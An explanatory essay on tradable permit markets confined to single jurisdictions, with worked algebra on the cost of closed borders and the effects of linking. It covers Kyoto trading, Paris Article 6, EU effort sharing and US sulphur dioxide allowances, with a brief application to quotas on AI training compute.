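# Tradable Permits Confined to One Jurisdiction: Cost, Distribution, and the Case of AI Training Quotas

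## How a permit market works and what a border does to it

In a tradable permit system, a government caps the total amount of an activity, issues permits that add up to the cap, and lets firms trade them. Most experience with the method comes from air pollution, where it is called cap-and-trade or emissions trading. Proposals made in 2026 would extend it to the computing used to train large AI models.

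Nearly all existing permit markets stop at a border. Doda, Quemin and Taschini (2019), in *Linking permit markets multilaterally*, described systems that together covered almost a quarter of global emissions, including those of the European Union, South Korea, New Zealand and several American states and Canadian provinces. A firm in one system usually could not use a permit from another. That separation has a cost, and a little algebra shows how large it is and who bears it.

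### Caps, allowances and the price

A permit in these markets is usually called an allowance. It gives its holder the right to emit one unit, commonly a tonne of carbon dioxide. The cap is the total number of allowances the government issues for a period. At the end of the period, each firm must hand over one allowance for every unit it emitted.

A firm that is short of allowances can buy some or emit less. The cost of cutting one more unit of emissions is its marginal abatement cost, which normally rises as the firm cuts more, because firms take the cheapest measures first. Suppose allowances trade at 30. A firm that can cut a unit for 20 does better to cut it and sell the allowance, and it keeps going until its next unit would cost 30. A firm whose next cut would cost 50 does better to buy allowances until the cuts it still has to make cost no more than 30 each. Both firms end up with a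 marginal cost of 30. Moving a unit of cutting from one to the other would then save at most 30 and cost at least 30, so no other division of the cuts would achieve the same reduction for less.

*Efficiency without optimality*, a history of pollution pricing, traces the first suggestion of tradable permits to John Dales in 1968, who built on Ronald Coase's work of 1960. W. David Montgomery gave the formal proof in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (1972), starting from a result of Kenneth Arrow's. Pollution could in principle be priced by creating a separate market for each pairing of polluter and victim, but each market would have only one buyer and one seller, so there would be no competition to set the price. Licences avoid this problem because many polluters need the same one.

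Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, restate Montgomery's theorem that if firms minimise their costs and the market is competitive, trading leads to the cheapest pattern of emissions that meets the target, whatever the initial allocation of licences. The regulator does not need to know what it costs any firm to cut emissions.

Surprisingly, the initial allocation makes no difference to the outcome, because free allowances make a firm richer without changing how much it gains by cutting. Consider a firm that can cut a unit for 20 when the price of an allowance is 30. If the government gave it all its allowances free, it can cut the unit and sell the allowance it no longer needs. If it was given none, cutting the unit means it has one fewer to buy. Either way, the cut leaves it 10 ahead.

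Montgomery proved the theorem for licences that each cover pollution at a particular place, and Krupnick and colleagues worried that firms would have to assemble a costly portfolio of them. A gas such as carbon dioxide mixes evenly through the atmosphere, so a tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted and one kind of allowance is enough. The theorem also requires that a firm's allocation not depend on what the firm does afterwards. Verde, Galdi and colleagues (2020), in *Emissions trading systems with different levels of environmental ambition*, note that if a system's cap moves with output, the system charges firms for emitting while subsidising them for producing.

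### The cost of a closed border

Montgomery's result holds inside one market. Suppose instead that two jurisdictions, A and B, each have a cap and a market of their own, and that each cap requires a cut of 30 units. In A the marginal abatement cost of the q-th unit is 1q, so the first unit costs about 1 and the thirtieth about 30. In B it is 3q. (Think of B as a place that has already switched away from coal, say.)

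If A and B do not accept each other's allowances, each has a stand-alone price, the price in a market that cannot trade with any other. This price equals the cost of the last unit cut, which is 30 in A and 90 in B. The total cost of the cuts in each is the area under its marginal cost line, which is half of 30 × 30, or 450, in A and half of 30 × 90, or 1,350, in B. The combined cost is 1,800.

If the two jurisdictions link their markets, each accepts the other's allowances for compliance. A firm in B that was paying 90 can buy from A, where a firm can free an allowance by cutting one more unit for a little over 30. Allowances flow from A to B until the two marginal costs are equal at 45, with A cutting 45 units and B cutting 15. The total cut is still 60, but it now costs 1,012.5 in A and 337.5 in B, or 1,350 altogether. With the border closed to trade, the same cut cost 450 more, an increase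 of a third. That 450 is the gains from trade, meaning the fall in total cost, for the same total cut, when allowances can move.

A now cuts more than before and B cuts less, and B buys 15 allowances from A at 45 each, for a total of 675. A's extra cuts cost 562.5, so it gains 112.5. B saves 1,012.5 on cuts it no longer makes, so it gains 337.5 after paying A.

The same steps give a general result for any pair of straight cost lines. Write sA and sB for the slopes (1 and 3 here), pA and pB for the stand-alone prices, and x for the number of allowances that cross from A to B. Each one that crosses raises marginal cost in A by sA and lowers it in B by sB. Trade stops when

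pA + sA·x = pB − sB·x, which gives x = (pB − pA) / (sA + sB).

In the example that is 60 / 4, or 15. The first allowance to cross saves nearly the whole price gap and the last saves nothing, with a straight line between, so the total saving is half the gap times x:

gains from trade = (pB − pA)² / (2(sA + sB)).

Here that is 3,600 / 8 = 450. Each side's part is also a triangle. A sells x allowances at a price that ends up sA·x above its old one, and earns sA·x²/2 over its costs. B likewise gains sB·x²/2. Each side's gain is therefore proportional to its slope, so A gets one quarter of the total and B gets three quarters. Quemin and de Perthuis (2018), in *Transitional Restricted Linkage Between Emissions Trading Schemes*, derive the same split from a model in which the two jurisdictions differ only in their cost slopes. Doda and colleagues extend the algebra to any number of jurisdictions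 and show that the linked price is an average of the stand-alone prices, with the most weight on the places where cutting is easiest to expand. The linked price of 45 is therefore closer to A's 30 than to B's 90.

Because the formula squares the price gap, doubling the gap quadruples the gain from linking. A border therefore costs little between similar markets and a lot between very different ones. Even a gap that averages zero over the years has a cost. If A's price were 60 above B's in half of all years and 60 below it in the other half, a link would save 450 every year, with allowances flowing in opposite directions in the two kinds of year. Doda and colleagues estimated the savings from linking hypothetical carbon markets in the power sectors of Australia, Canada, the European Union, South Korea and the United States, each meeting its pledge under the Paris climate agreement. Linking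 all five would save up to $3.26 billion a year in 2005 dollars, about $1.58 billion from lasting differences between the markets and $1.68 billion from shocks that hit them differently. Letting firms save and borrow allowances between years reduced the first part by roughly 30% and the second by roughly 60%, because moving allowances through time partly substitutes for moving them across borders.

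The slope of a market's cost line also depends on the market's size. With twice as many identical firms, the line is half as steep, because each firm needs to cut only half as much for a given total. The smaller partner therefore usually gets the larger share of the gain from linking, as Doda and Taschini (2017) prove in *Carbon dating* for two markets with the same technology. This matters when linking costs money, since governments have to negotiate, align their rules and build a trading platform. Doda and Taschini assume that they split this expense in proportion to size. Suppose A and B do the same, and A counts as three times the size of B because its line is a third as steep. A then pays three quarters of the expense. If the expense were between 150 and 450, the pair would gain overall but A would lose, so A would refuse to link unless B compensated it.

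Closing the border would have added no cost if the regulators had set A's target at 45 and B's at 15 from the start, because both stand-alone prices would have been 45 and no one would have wanted to trade across it. Krupnick and colleagues considered a version of this for a single region divided into zones, each with its own permit market, and saw several problems. To divide the cap correctly, the authority must know every source's abatement costs and solve the whole cost problem itself, and they remark that with that much information it would hardly need a market. It would have to redo the calculation whenever firms grew, closed or found a better technology. Each zone would also have fewer traders, which would weaken competition and make prices less certain.

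Even a perfect division would leave a question of fairness, because A would pay 1,012.5 for its cuts without receiving the 675 from B. Trade lets two governments agree on who should pay without also settling where the cuts happen, but when the border is closed, each side has to pay for the cuts it makes.

The analysis so far takes the caps as given, but governments choose them. If A's government had issued one more allowance before linking, its firms would have saved about 30. In the linked market the extra allowance is worth about 34 to A, because it sells for 45 but the added supply takes about 11 off what A earns from the 15 it was already selling. Linking therefore slightly increases A's incentive to loosen its cap, while it reduces B's from 90 to about 56. The example doesn't settle which effect is larger in general, but Verde and colleagues, reviewing the theoretical literature, report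 that linked governments which set their caps without cooperating usually end up cutting less in total. An extreme case is surplus allowances, or "hot air", which are allowances issued above what a jurisdiction would have emitted anyway. In a closed market they only make the home cap meaningless, but in a linked market firms elsewhere can buy them and emit more.

### Letting some allowances through

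Governments can choose arrangements between a ban on cross-border trade and a full link, most obviously a limit on quantity. If B's government lets in at most 5 of A's allowances, A cuts 35 units and B cuts 25.

| | No trade | At most 5 allowances cross | Full link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units cut in A | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| Units cut in B | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| Price in A | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| Price in B | 90 | 75 | 45 |
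| Cost of cuts in A | 450 | 612.5 | 1,012.5 |
| Cost of cuts in B | 1,350 | 937.5 | 337.5 |
| Total cost | 1,800 | 1,550 | 1,350 |

The first third of the trade produces more than half of the saving, 250 out of 450, because the cost gap between the two sides is widest when the first allowances cross the border. That is a decent reason for a government nervous about linking to start small.

But the limit leaves two prices, 35 in A and 75 in B, and either buyers or sellers capture the difference of 40 on each of the 5 allowances traded. This scarcity rent makes up 200 of the 250 saved. If B's firms can buy at A's price, they keep the rent, and B gains 237.5 while A gains 12.5. If A's sellers can charge B's price, A gains 212.5, nearly double what it would gain from a full link. Quemin and de Perthuis stress that nobody can be sure in advance who will capture the rent, and that the prices in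 cross-border deals may then be a poor guide to what cutting costs.

They also point out that a restriction always raises total cost compared with a full link but can still benefit one of the parties. In the example, either side can gain from a limit. If B's firms keep the rent, B does best with a limit of 12 allowances, which yields it 360, compared with 337.5 under a full link. So a government that argues for a limit on grounds of caution may also stand to gain from a better price.

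A tax on allowances at the border has a similar effect, but it is clearer who gets the money. A charge of 40 per allowance would also hold the trade to 5, and the 200 would go to whichever government levied it. Quemin and de Perthuis think such a tax would be harder to legislate, and the nearest precedent they found was a levy on China's exports of carbon credits. Governments could also set an exchange rate, such as requiring two of A's allowances for each unit emitted in B. Total emissions would then change with the volume of trade, and a badly chosen rate can leave the parties worse off than having no link.

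A one-way link, in which B accepts A's allowances but A does not accept B's, would give the same result as a full link in this example, because allowances would flow only from A to B. A one-way link in the opposite direction would have no effect. Norway and the European aviation sector joined the European Union's market through one-way links. Quemin and de Perthuis decline to name an ideal restriction, but they regard one-way links as a practical route to a full link.

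### Who gains and who loses on each side

In these models, no jurisdiction loses from a full link if caps are fixed. But Doda and colleagues explicitly leave out what happens inside each jurisdiction, where most of the money moves.

Suppose that A and B each emitted 100 units before the caps and that each government issued 70 allowances. Linking raises the price in A from 30 to 45, so the value of A's 70 allowances rises from 2,100 to 3,150. Whoever first received them is 1,050 richer. Costs for A's emitters, including both what they spend on cuts and the value of an allowance for every unit they still emit, rise from 2,550 to 3,487.5. In B the price halves, so those who first received allowances lose and emitters gain.

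| Effect of a full link | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the 70 allowances, before | 2,100 | 6,300 |
| Value of the 70 allowances, after | 3,150 | 3,150 |
| Change for the original holders of the allowances | +1,050 | −3,150 |
| Change for emitters, who cut or cover each unit | −937.5 | +3,487.5 |
| Net change for the jurisdiction | +112.5 | +337.5 |

In A, one group gains 1,050 and another loses 937.5, leaving a net gain of 112.5. The sums are larger in B. Verde and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which a link benefits buyers in the high-price system and sellers in the low-price system, while sellers in the high-price system and buyers in the low-price system lose. An industry association in A that opposed the link could be right about its members' interests.

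Who the original holders are depends on how the government hands out the allowances. If it auctions them, the treasury receives their value. A's treasury would take in 1,050 more after linking, enough to compensate its emitters in full with 112.5 left over. B's treasury would lose half of its auction revenue, so its finance ministry might well object to the link even though it saves the country money. If the government gives the allowances away, the recipients keep the value. If firms in A received all 70 free, they would gain 112.5 as a group, but a firm with more allowances than it needs would profit from the higher price, while one that must buy would pay more. By Montgomery's theorem, neither method changes which firms cut or by how much, so long as the free allocation doesn't depend on later behaviour. Firms still have good reason to lobby hard over the choice, because the allowances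 are worth thousands even in this small example.

Some of the resistance to linking has little to do with these sums. B's firms send 675 abroad every period, and Verde and colleagues observe that such payments are more conspicuous than the savings they buy, even where the savings are larger. B's government may have wanted a price of 90 to push firms towards new technology, but the price is now 45 and depends partly on A's policies. B also loses any side benefits, such as cleaner local air, from the 15 cuts that have moved to A. Verde and colleagues conclude that links between systems with the widest price gaps offer the most but are also the hardest to get through a legislature.

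The result that no jurisdiction loses from a link does not always hold. The models cover only the allowance market, but a higher allowance price in A also raises electricity prices, which hurts A's households and exporters. Quemin and de Perthuis cite simulations by Gavard and colleagues of a link between China and either the United States or Europe, in which China sold allowances. Under a full link, China lost more in consumption from higher power prices than it earned from its allowances. It did better when the trade was limited. The models' straight cost lines are also an approximation, presumably a rougher one the further a link moves prices from their starting point.

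So far, all emissions in the example have been under one of the two caps. Leakage is the part of a cut inside the border that is offset by extra activity outside it. If a cap raises the price of power from A's plants and A's customers switch to plants in a neighbouring place with no cap, the neighbour's emissions rise and the world total falls by less than A's recorded cut. Governments can respond with a border adjustment, a charge or rule that makes imports bear the same allowance cost as domestic production.

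### The same market with computing in place of emissions

A training run is the continuous computing job that produces an AI model, and a frontier run is one of the largest of its time. The computing work involved is called compute and is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A quota on training runs would cap the compute that developers may use in a period, or the number of specialised chips they may hold, and a compute permit would be a right to a stated quantity of either. The value a developer gives up by training with one unit less would take the place of marginal abatement cost. The algebra of A and B would still apply, because it requires only a fixed total and that the value lost rise with each unit given up. A country that held its developers to such a quota and barred them from buying permits abroad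 would be in B's position with the border closed if its developers valued the last unit of compute more than developers elsewhere did, and in A's position if they valued it less.

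## Kyoto, Paris and the EU's national targets: trade between governments

The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in December 1997, applied permit trading to whole countries. Thirty-nine parties, nearly all of them industrial states, accepted caps on their greenhouse gas emissions for the years 2008 to 2012. Each cap worked as a stock of allowances, and a government that expected to exceed its cap could buy from one with allowances to spare.

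Weyant and Hill's *Introduction and Overview* (1999) explains that the Kyoto caps together would have put emissions about 5% below their 1990 level. Most of Western Europe had to cut by 8%, the United States by 7%, and Japan and Canada by 6%. Russia and Ukraine could emit as much as they had in 1990, and Australia could emit 8% more. The caps covered six gases, weighted by how much each warms the atmosphere.

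Under the Kyoto Protocol, a government could trade its allowances itself or pass them to firms and let the firms trade across borders. The treaty left most of the rules for later but required trading to be "supplemental" to action at home. It also created the Clean Development Mechanism, through which projects in countries without caps could earn credits for cutting emissions and sell them to countries with caps. It set no penalty for missing a target.

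### What the models predicted

Before any of this took effect, economists tried to estimate the cost of keeping the national markets apart. The Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University asked 13 teams to run the same scenarios for 2010 on their own models. In one, every country met its target alone. In another, the capped countries traded freely with each other. A "double bubble" scenario split the capped countries into two trading blocs, the European Union and the rest. The widest scenario allowed trade worldwide and capped each poorer country at the emissions it would have had anyway. The teams treated that one as a benchmark because they doubted that governments could negotiate such a market in time.

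Trade among the capped countries roughly halved the allowance price in the four rich regions that Weyant and Hill compare, and global trade lowered it further. Most models projected that American emissions would rise to about 30% above the 1990 level by 2010, against a target of 7% below it, so the United States would have to use some expensive measures. China's emissions would at least double, but its cap under global trade required no cuts, so it could sell the reductions from all its cheapest measures. The "double bubble", in which the EU and the other capped countries traded separately, raised the EU's costs compared with a single market because the EU could no longer buy cheaper cuts from Russia and the United States.

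The models agreed much less about amounts. The IPCC's *International Emissions Quota Trading Regimes*, part of a 2001 assessment by the United Nations' climate panel, combines the Forum's results with three other studies:

| Region | Carbon price without trade, $ per tonne of carbon | Loss of GDP without trade | Loss of GDP with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 85–410 | 0.45–1.96% | 0.31–1.03% |
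| OECD Europe | 20–966 | 0.31–2.08% | 0.13–0.73% |
| Japan | 122–1,074 | 0.25–1.88% | 0.05–0.52% |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 46–423 | not given | not given |

A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so $100 per tonne of carbon is about $27 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The ends of a range may come from different models, so subtracting one column from another does not give the saving in any particular model.

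The common price in the models ranged from $20 to $224 with trade among the capped countries, and from $15 to $86 with global trade. The IPCC explains that the cost of cutting emissions is more uncertain for each region than for all of them together. If cuts in Japan turn out to be unexpectedly expensive, a Japanese buyer can buy allowances elsewhere. Trade therefore works partly as insurance, which is valuable to a government that has to accept a cap years before it knows its cost.

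One reason the models differ is that each team made its own forecast of emissions without a treaty. A cap is a fixed number, so any change in the forecast changes the required cut by the same amount. Ellerman and Sue Wing (2000), in *Supplementarity*, run two forecasts through the same cost curves. Total emissions in the capped countries are only 9% lower in the second forecast, but the required cut is about half as large. The annual cost of meeting the caps falls from $102.4 billion to $55.2 billion without trade, and from $32.5 billion to $6.1 billion with free trade. Trade therefore saves 68% of the cost in the first forecast and 89% in the second.

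The teams also disagreed about how readily people and firms respond to higher energy prices, and how quickly power stations and factories wear out and are replaced by cleaner ones. In some models the carbon price rose in nearly a straight line as cuts deepened, while in others it rose with the square of the cut or faster. Most of the models left out unemployment and financial disruption. In the Oxford Economic Forecasting model, which was built around them, these costs could be large, especially when countries could trade very little. Most of the models may therefore understate the cost of barring trade between countries, at least in the first years.

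Smaller studies that the IPCC collected fit the earlier result that the gain from linking grows with the square of the price gap. In one, Kyoto cost the United States and Canada $720 billion without trade. Trading allowances and electricity with each other reduced that by only $50 billion, but adding India brought it down to $340 billion. In another, trade between Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland saved about 15%.

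The models also estimated leakage, the rise in emissions elsewhere as a share of the cut in the capped countries. The IPCC's *Global, Regional, and National Costs and Ancillary Benefits of Mitigation*, a chapter of the same assessment, reports estimates of 5% to 20%, compared with almost zero to 70% in earlier work. It cautions that the newer estimates may be close together partly because the models share assumptions and data. Leakage was lower with trade than without it, because less heavy industrial production shifts to other countries when compliance is cheaper.

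### The surplus in Russia and Ukraine

Russia's and Ukraine's caps equalled their 1990 emissions, but their emissions had fallen since then as their economies contracted sharply. Both countries were therefore likely to have surplus allowances to sell without making any cuts. Ellerman and Sue Wing's main forecast for 2010 put the surplus at 202 million tonnes of carbon in the former Soviet Union and 45 million in eastern Europe. Together, these could cover 22% of the 1,112 million tonnes that the four rich regions needed to cut. In the lower forecast, the surplus could cover 46% of the cuts needed.

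Part of the $70 billion a year that trade appears to save in the modelling comes from cutting emissions less. If every country meets its target alone, the surplus goes unused and the rich regions cut the full 1,112 million tonnes. If they can buy the surplus, the total cut falls to 865 million tonnes.

Ellerman and Sue Wing published their cost curves, so the gains from trade can be calculated separately from the savings due to the surplus. If all six regions in their model had shared a cut of 1,112 million tonnes at the lowest cost, the price would have been about $138 per tonne of carbon and the total cost about $61 billion. The gains from trade for the same total cut were therefore about $41 billion, and the other $28 billion or so came from the surplus. Studies that report only the difference between "no trade" and "trade" attribute both amounts to the market.

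The surplus arguably did less harm than this suggests. Kyoto let governments save unused allowances for later periods, so an allowance that Russia did not sell in 2010 could still have permitted a tonne of emissions afterwards. This depends on later caps being tight enough for someone to need the saved allowances, and on governments continuing to honour them.

The United States never ratified the treaty, and it would have made more than half of the purchases in Ellerman and Sue Wing's main forecast. In their lower forecast, the remaining rich regions needed to cut 283 million tonnes, while surplus allowances covered 374 million. With more allowances than buyers could use, the price in a competitive market would have fallen to about zero. The large savings predicted from Kyoto trading were for a market with the United States as its main buyer, but it dropped out before trading began.

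### A ceiling on buying abroad

The European Union worried that rich countries would buy their way out of cutting emissions at home. In June 1999 it proposed a numerical definition of "supplemental" that limited a country's purchases to the higher of two amounts. The first was 5% of the average of five times its base-year emissions and its allowances for the five-year period. The second was half the gap between those allowances and five times its actual emissions in any one year from 1994 to 2002. The proposal used recorded emissions because no one can observe what a country would have emitted without a treaty.

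Any binding ceiling raises total cost, but Ellerman and Sue Wing's main point concerns who bears it. A country under a tighter ceiling cuts more at home, at a marginal cost c that is above the market price p. It also buys fewer allowances, and if it is a large buyer, or if many buyers face the same rule, the market price falls. For a country that buys m allowances,

change in its cost = (c − p) × extra cuts at home + m × change in p.

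The first term is a loss, and the second is a saving because p falls. When a ceiling has only just begun to bind, c is close to p, so the loss on each extra cut is tiny, while the lower price applies to every allowance the country still buys. A mild ceiling therefore makes the buyer better off. As the ceiling tightens, c rises and m shrinks until the loss exceeds the saving.

Buyers could push the price down in the same way by agreeing to buy less, a form of market power economists call monopsony. Here the buyers don't need to collude, or even want a lower price, because the rule restrains all of them at once. Earlier studies had found that the United States, which opposed ceilings, would gain from them, while the EU, which proposed them, would gain less or nothing. Ellerman and Sue Wing show that this result follows from restricting demand, whereas one group of modellers had attributed it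 to the particular assumptions they made.

In the main forecast, every buyer would make at least 53% of its required cut at home even under free trade, so requiring a smaller share than that would change nothing. Buyers as a group do best when the required share is 70%. At 80%, they need fewer allowances than the surplus alone can supply, so the price collapses and the sellers earn almost nothing. Buyers as a group become worse off than under free trade only when the required share reaches a little over 85%.

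The EU's formula would have required between 72% and 77%, depending on the region. On its own, it would have reduced the worldwide gains from trade by about a fifth and given buyers nearly the best result they could get. This assumes that buyers, not sellers, keep the scarcity rent.

The full proposal would have worked quite differently, because it also limited sales. The 5% formula would have let the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe sell 66 million tonnes, about a quarter of their surplus. Without exceptions, that limit would have eliminated nearly all the gains from trade. But a further clause let countries exceed either ceiling if they could prove they had made matching cuts at home. If that clause had worked perfectly, the proposal would have reduced the gains from $70 billion to about $50 billion. Sellers would have received roughly 60% of that $50 billion, because scarcer allowances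 sell for more.

Ellerman and Sue Wing doubted that the clause would work. To prove that it has cut emissions, a government must show what it would have emitted otherwise, and critics can always produce a different forecast. Suppose a country bought allowances for 60 million tonnes but could prove only 40 million tonnes of cuts at home. It would apparently be 20 million tonnes short, even though it held enough allowances.

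Sellers might also have had market power even without a rule creating it. Weyant and Hill warned that Russia, as the dominant seller, could hold back allowances to raise the price. They also reported that three of the Forum's teams found that restrictions on trade among the capped countries could double the cost of compliance. None of this was tested, because the detailed rules that governments agreed in 2001 required domestic action to be a "significant element" of each country's effort but set no numerical ceiling. The algebra behind the buyers' gain is hard to dispute, but the dollar figures come from one set of cost curves and one forecast.

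### Caps that governments choose with trade in mind

The estimates above take the caps as fixed. Helm's *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices* (2003) instead lets each government choose its own cap, and compares the caps governments would choose with and without trade. D'Amato and Valentini's *A Note on International Emissions Trading with Endogenous Allowance Choices* (2011) restates the model in two stages. Governments first decide how many allowances to issue, each taking the others' decisions as given, and then firms trade them.

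Without trade, a government issues allowances until the cost that one more would save its firms equals the harm that one more tonne would do to its own country. It ignores the harm to everyone else. With trade, another allowance is worth the market price p, less a little for a seller and plus a little for a buyer, because issuing it lowers the price. If d is the harm to the country from one more tonne and k is the fall in price from one more allowance, the government stops issuing when

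p − d = k × (allowances the country sells),

where purchases count as negative sales. A country with d below p therefore ends up selling, and one with d above p ends up buying. Adding the equation up over all countries makes the sales and purchases cancel, so the price equals the average of the countries' d.

The markets of A and B illustrate how this affects total emissions. As before, each country would emit 100 units without a cap, and marginal cost rises by 1 per unit cut in A and by 3 in B, so k is 0.75. For simplicity, suppose that d does not depend on how much the two countries emit.

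| | Allowances in A | Allowances in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per tonne of 30 in A and 90 in B: no trade | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| The same: with trade | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Harm per tonne of 60 in A and 30 in B: no trade | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| The same: with trade | 35 | 105 | 140 |

In both cases, the country that expects less harm from emissions issues more allowances once it can sell them, and the other country issues fewer. When B expects more harm, it cuts its allowances by more than A adds, and total emissions fall from 140 to 120. When A expects more harm, B adds more than A cuts, and total emissions rise from 130 to 140. B then issues 105 allowances, 5 more than it would emit with no policy. Russia's surplus came from an economic collapse, but B creates its surplus because it can sell the allowances.

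The difference depends on which country can expand its cuts more easily. When A is the worried country, it makes 60 units of fairly cheap cuts without trade. With trade, the price in A falls from 60 to 45, so A cuts 15 units less, while B faces a higher price but cuts only 5 units more. The total cut therefore falls by 10 units. If the worried country has the steeper cost line, the same averaging of prices increases the total cut.

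Helm finds that the countries' right to refuse a link does not always protect against the bad case. Countries may unanimously approve a market that increases pollution, and one country may block a market that would reduce it. In the example the right does protect them, because A's combined cost of cuts, purchases and climate harm would rise from 9,600 to about 10,300, so A would not agree to trade. *International emissions trading with endogenous taxes* (2010) uses a related model and concludes, more bleakly, that trade mainly redistributes income and leaves emissions at about the inefficient level that governments would choose without cooperating.

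One remedy is to fix the caps before allowing trade, so that governments can't issue extra allowances to sell. D'Amato and Valentini consider a strong form of this, in which a single authority sets the total for everyone. It counts the harm to all countries, so the price equals the sum of the countries' d values instead of their average. In the second case above, the price would be 90 and emissions would fall to 80, compared with 130 or 140 when the governments choose separately. In this example, failing to cooperate on the caps therefore does far more damage than trade does.

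D'Amato and Valentini also prove that some countries can lose from central control even when there is a total gain, and giving them more allowances is not always enough to win them over. They point to the European Union as a partial solution, because member states first needed the European Commission's approval for their allocations to industry, and the Commission later took more control over the total.

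Governments set their Kyoto caps before they settled the rules of trade, but they bargained over those caps knowing that trade was coming. The caps also covered only five years, so each later round gives governments another chance to ask for a loose cap, and a country that expects to sell has a reason to do so. Fixing the caps first therefore works only until they expire, unless someone other than the seller controls the next cap.

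### Article 6 of the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 moved further from central control by letting each government set its own target. Article 6 lets one country count cuts made in another, provided the selling country adds the transferred tonnes back to its own emissions record. This prevents both countries from claiming the same cuts, but a government can still choose a target that is easy to beat and sell the difference, which is the behaviour Helm described.

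A team led by Jae Edmonds estimated in 2019 that full cooperation under Article 6 could save about $250 billion a year by 2030, more than half the cost of meeting the national targets separately. Governments could instead spend the savings on cutting about 5 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The estimate assumes that every country meets its target and that trade equalises marginal costs around the world. The further cuts also require governments to tighten their targets as trade makes them cheaper to meet, and in Helm's model only some would.

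Trade under the Paris Agreement began on a very small scale. The first transfer that a buyer could count towards its Paris target came around the beginning of 2024, when Switzerland acquired about 1,900 tonnes of emission cuts from an electric bus programme in Bangkok. Whether such trade saves money depends on what the buyer would have spent on cuts at home and whether the seller would have made its cuts anyway, so even a much larger volume would not by itself show a saving.

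Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism left a longer record of trade between rich and poor countries. Green, Sterner and Wagner (2014), in *The politics of market linkage*, credit it with moving billions of dollars to developing countries, with China as the dominant seller. The mechanism's credits came from projects in countries without an emissions cap, so their number had no natural limit. Each credit also depended on an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project.

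Like Verde and colleagues, Green and colleagues expect the most valuable links to meet the most resistance. Green and colleagues mean links between rich and poor countries, which would require both sides to agree on how much the poorer country should cut even without the link. By 2014, nearly all direct links between markets joined rich jurisdictions, such as California and Quebec, or the EU and Norway. Much of the saving in a global estimate such as the one for Article 6 comes from the trades that governments find hardest to approve.

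### Effort sharing inside the European Union

Trade between governments might be easiest in the European Union, whose members share a legislature, a court and a common climate target. Large factories and power stations trade permits in a single EU market. For most other emissions, including those from road transport, buildings, farming and waste, the Effort Sharing Regulation gives each member state its own cap. The EU adopted the regulation in 2018 and tightened it in 2023 to require a 40% cut in these emissions from their 2005 level by 2030. It set national targets largely according to income, from 10% for Bulgaria to 50% for Germany and several other rich members.

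A state that emits less than its cap can save the difference or sell it to another state, and one that emits more can borrow a limited amount from its own future allocation. States may also sell in advance up to 10% of their allocation for each year from 2021 to 2025, and up to 15% for each year from 2026 to 2030. Once a year's accounts are final, a state can sell all of its remaining surplus. A state that is still short must make up the missing tonnes the following year, plus 8%.

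The distribution of gains was already a problem when the EU debated Kyoto's ceilings. *Supplementarity in the European carbon emission market* applied the EU's own proposals to trade among its members and found important differences in which states would gain. It treated the choice of ceiling as a vote in which each government would back the version that favoured it. Governments that shared a position on buying from Russia could therefore be divided if they applied it to trade with each other.

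The numerical limits in the current regulation look fairly loose, since they do not apply to a surplus that a state has already achieved. The rule that only governments can trade is more restrictive. A German haulier or landlord can't buy a cheaper emissions cut in Bulgaria, so the saving is available only if Germany's government decides to buy and another government agrees to sell. The two governments negotiate directly, with no exchange where they could see the going price.

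Governments have made such purchases mainly to cover shortfalls at the end of a compliance period. Germany bought allocations for about 11 million tonnes from Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Hungary to comply with the rules for 2013 to 2020. Its next purchase could be much larger, because its environment agency projected in 2025 that the country would exceed its allocations for 2021 to 2030 by more than 200 million tonnes. If other large states are also short, the few governments with a surplus will be able to bargain for a high price. Germany could avoid paying it by cutting more emissions at home, but emissions from transport and heating fall slowly, and the period will be over by the time the final accounts are ready.

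## Sulphur dioxide in the United States: when the place of pollution matters

Sulphur dioxide, unlike carbon dioxide, does more harm in some places than in others. It comes mostly from burning coal and harms the people and lakes downwind, so moving a ton of emissions from one plant to another can change the damage even though total emissions stay the same. The United States has let power plants trade sulphur dioxide allowances since the 1990s. The market began with no limits on trade between regions, and several states then tried to add some.

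### A national market

In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to halve power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions from their 1980 level, mainly to reduce acid rain. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes the resulting Acid Rain Program. Phase I, from 1995 to 1999, covered the 263 most polluting generating units, almost all of them east of the Mississippi. Phase II began in 2000 and extended the market to nearly every fossil-fuel plant in the continental United States, under a long-run cap of 8.95 million tons a year. The government gave plants free allowances, based largely on how much fuel each unit had burned in 1985–87. Plants could save allowances for later years, and had to pay a $2,000 fine for each ton they emitted without one.

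The House first passed a bill that split the country into two regions and allowed trade only within each, and a Senate committee approved a similar one, but the final law let allowances be traded nationwide. A federal appeals court recounted this history in its 2003 opinion in *Clean Air Markets Group v. Pataki*, available on FindLaw. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the market, also refused New York's request for regional limits when it wrote the detailed rules.

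Power plants' emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while the electricity they made from coal rose by 25%. Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because Congress had deregulated the railways around 1980, which made it much cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to the railways and two thirds to the allowance market.

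### What trade saved, and compared with what

To estimate what trade saved, an economist has to decide what the government would have done instead. It might have ordered every plant to install a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur from the exhaust, or set a uniform performance standard, which holds every generating unit to the same ratio of emissions to fuel energy but lets its owner choose how to meet it. The performance standard would have cost much less than the scrubber mandate, so the estimated savings from trade are smaller when compared with it. Schmalensee and Stavins report savings of 15% to 90%, depending on the alternative and the years.

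Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, compared permit trading with a uniform standard of 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel energy. They estimated each plant's costs from data for 1985 to 1994, and assumed that trading would meet the cap at the lowest possible cost. Another team, led by Denny Ellerman, made a similar forecast.

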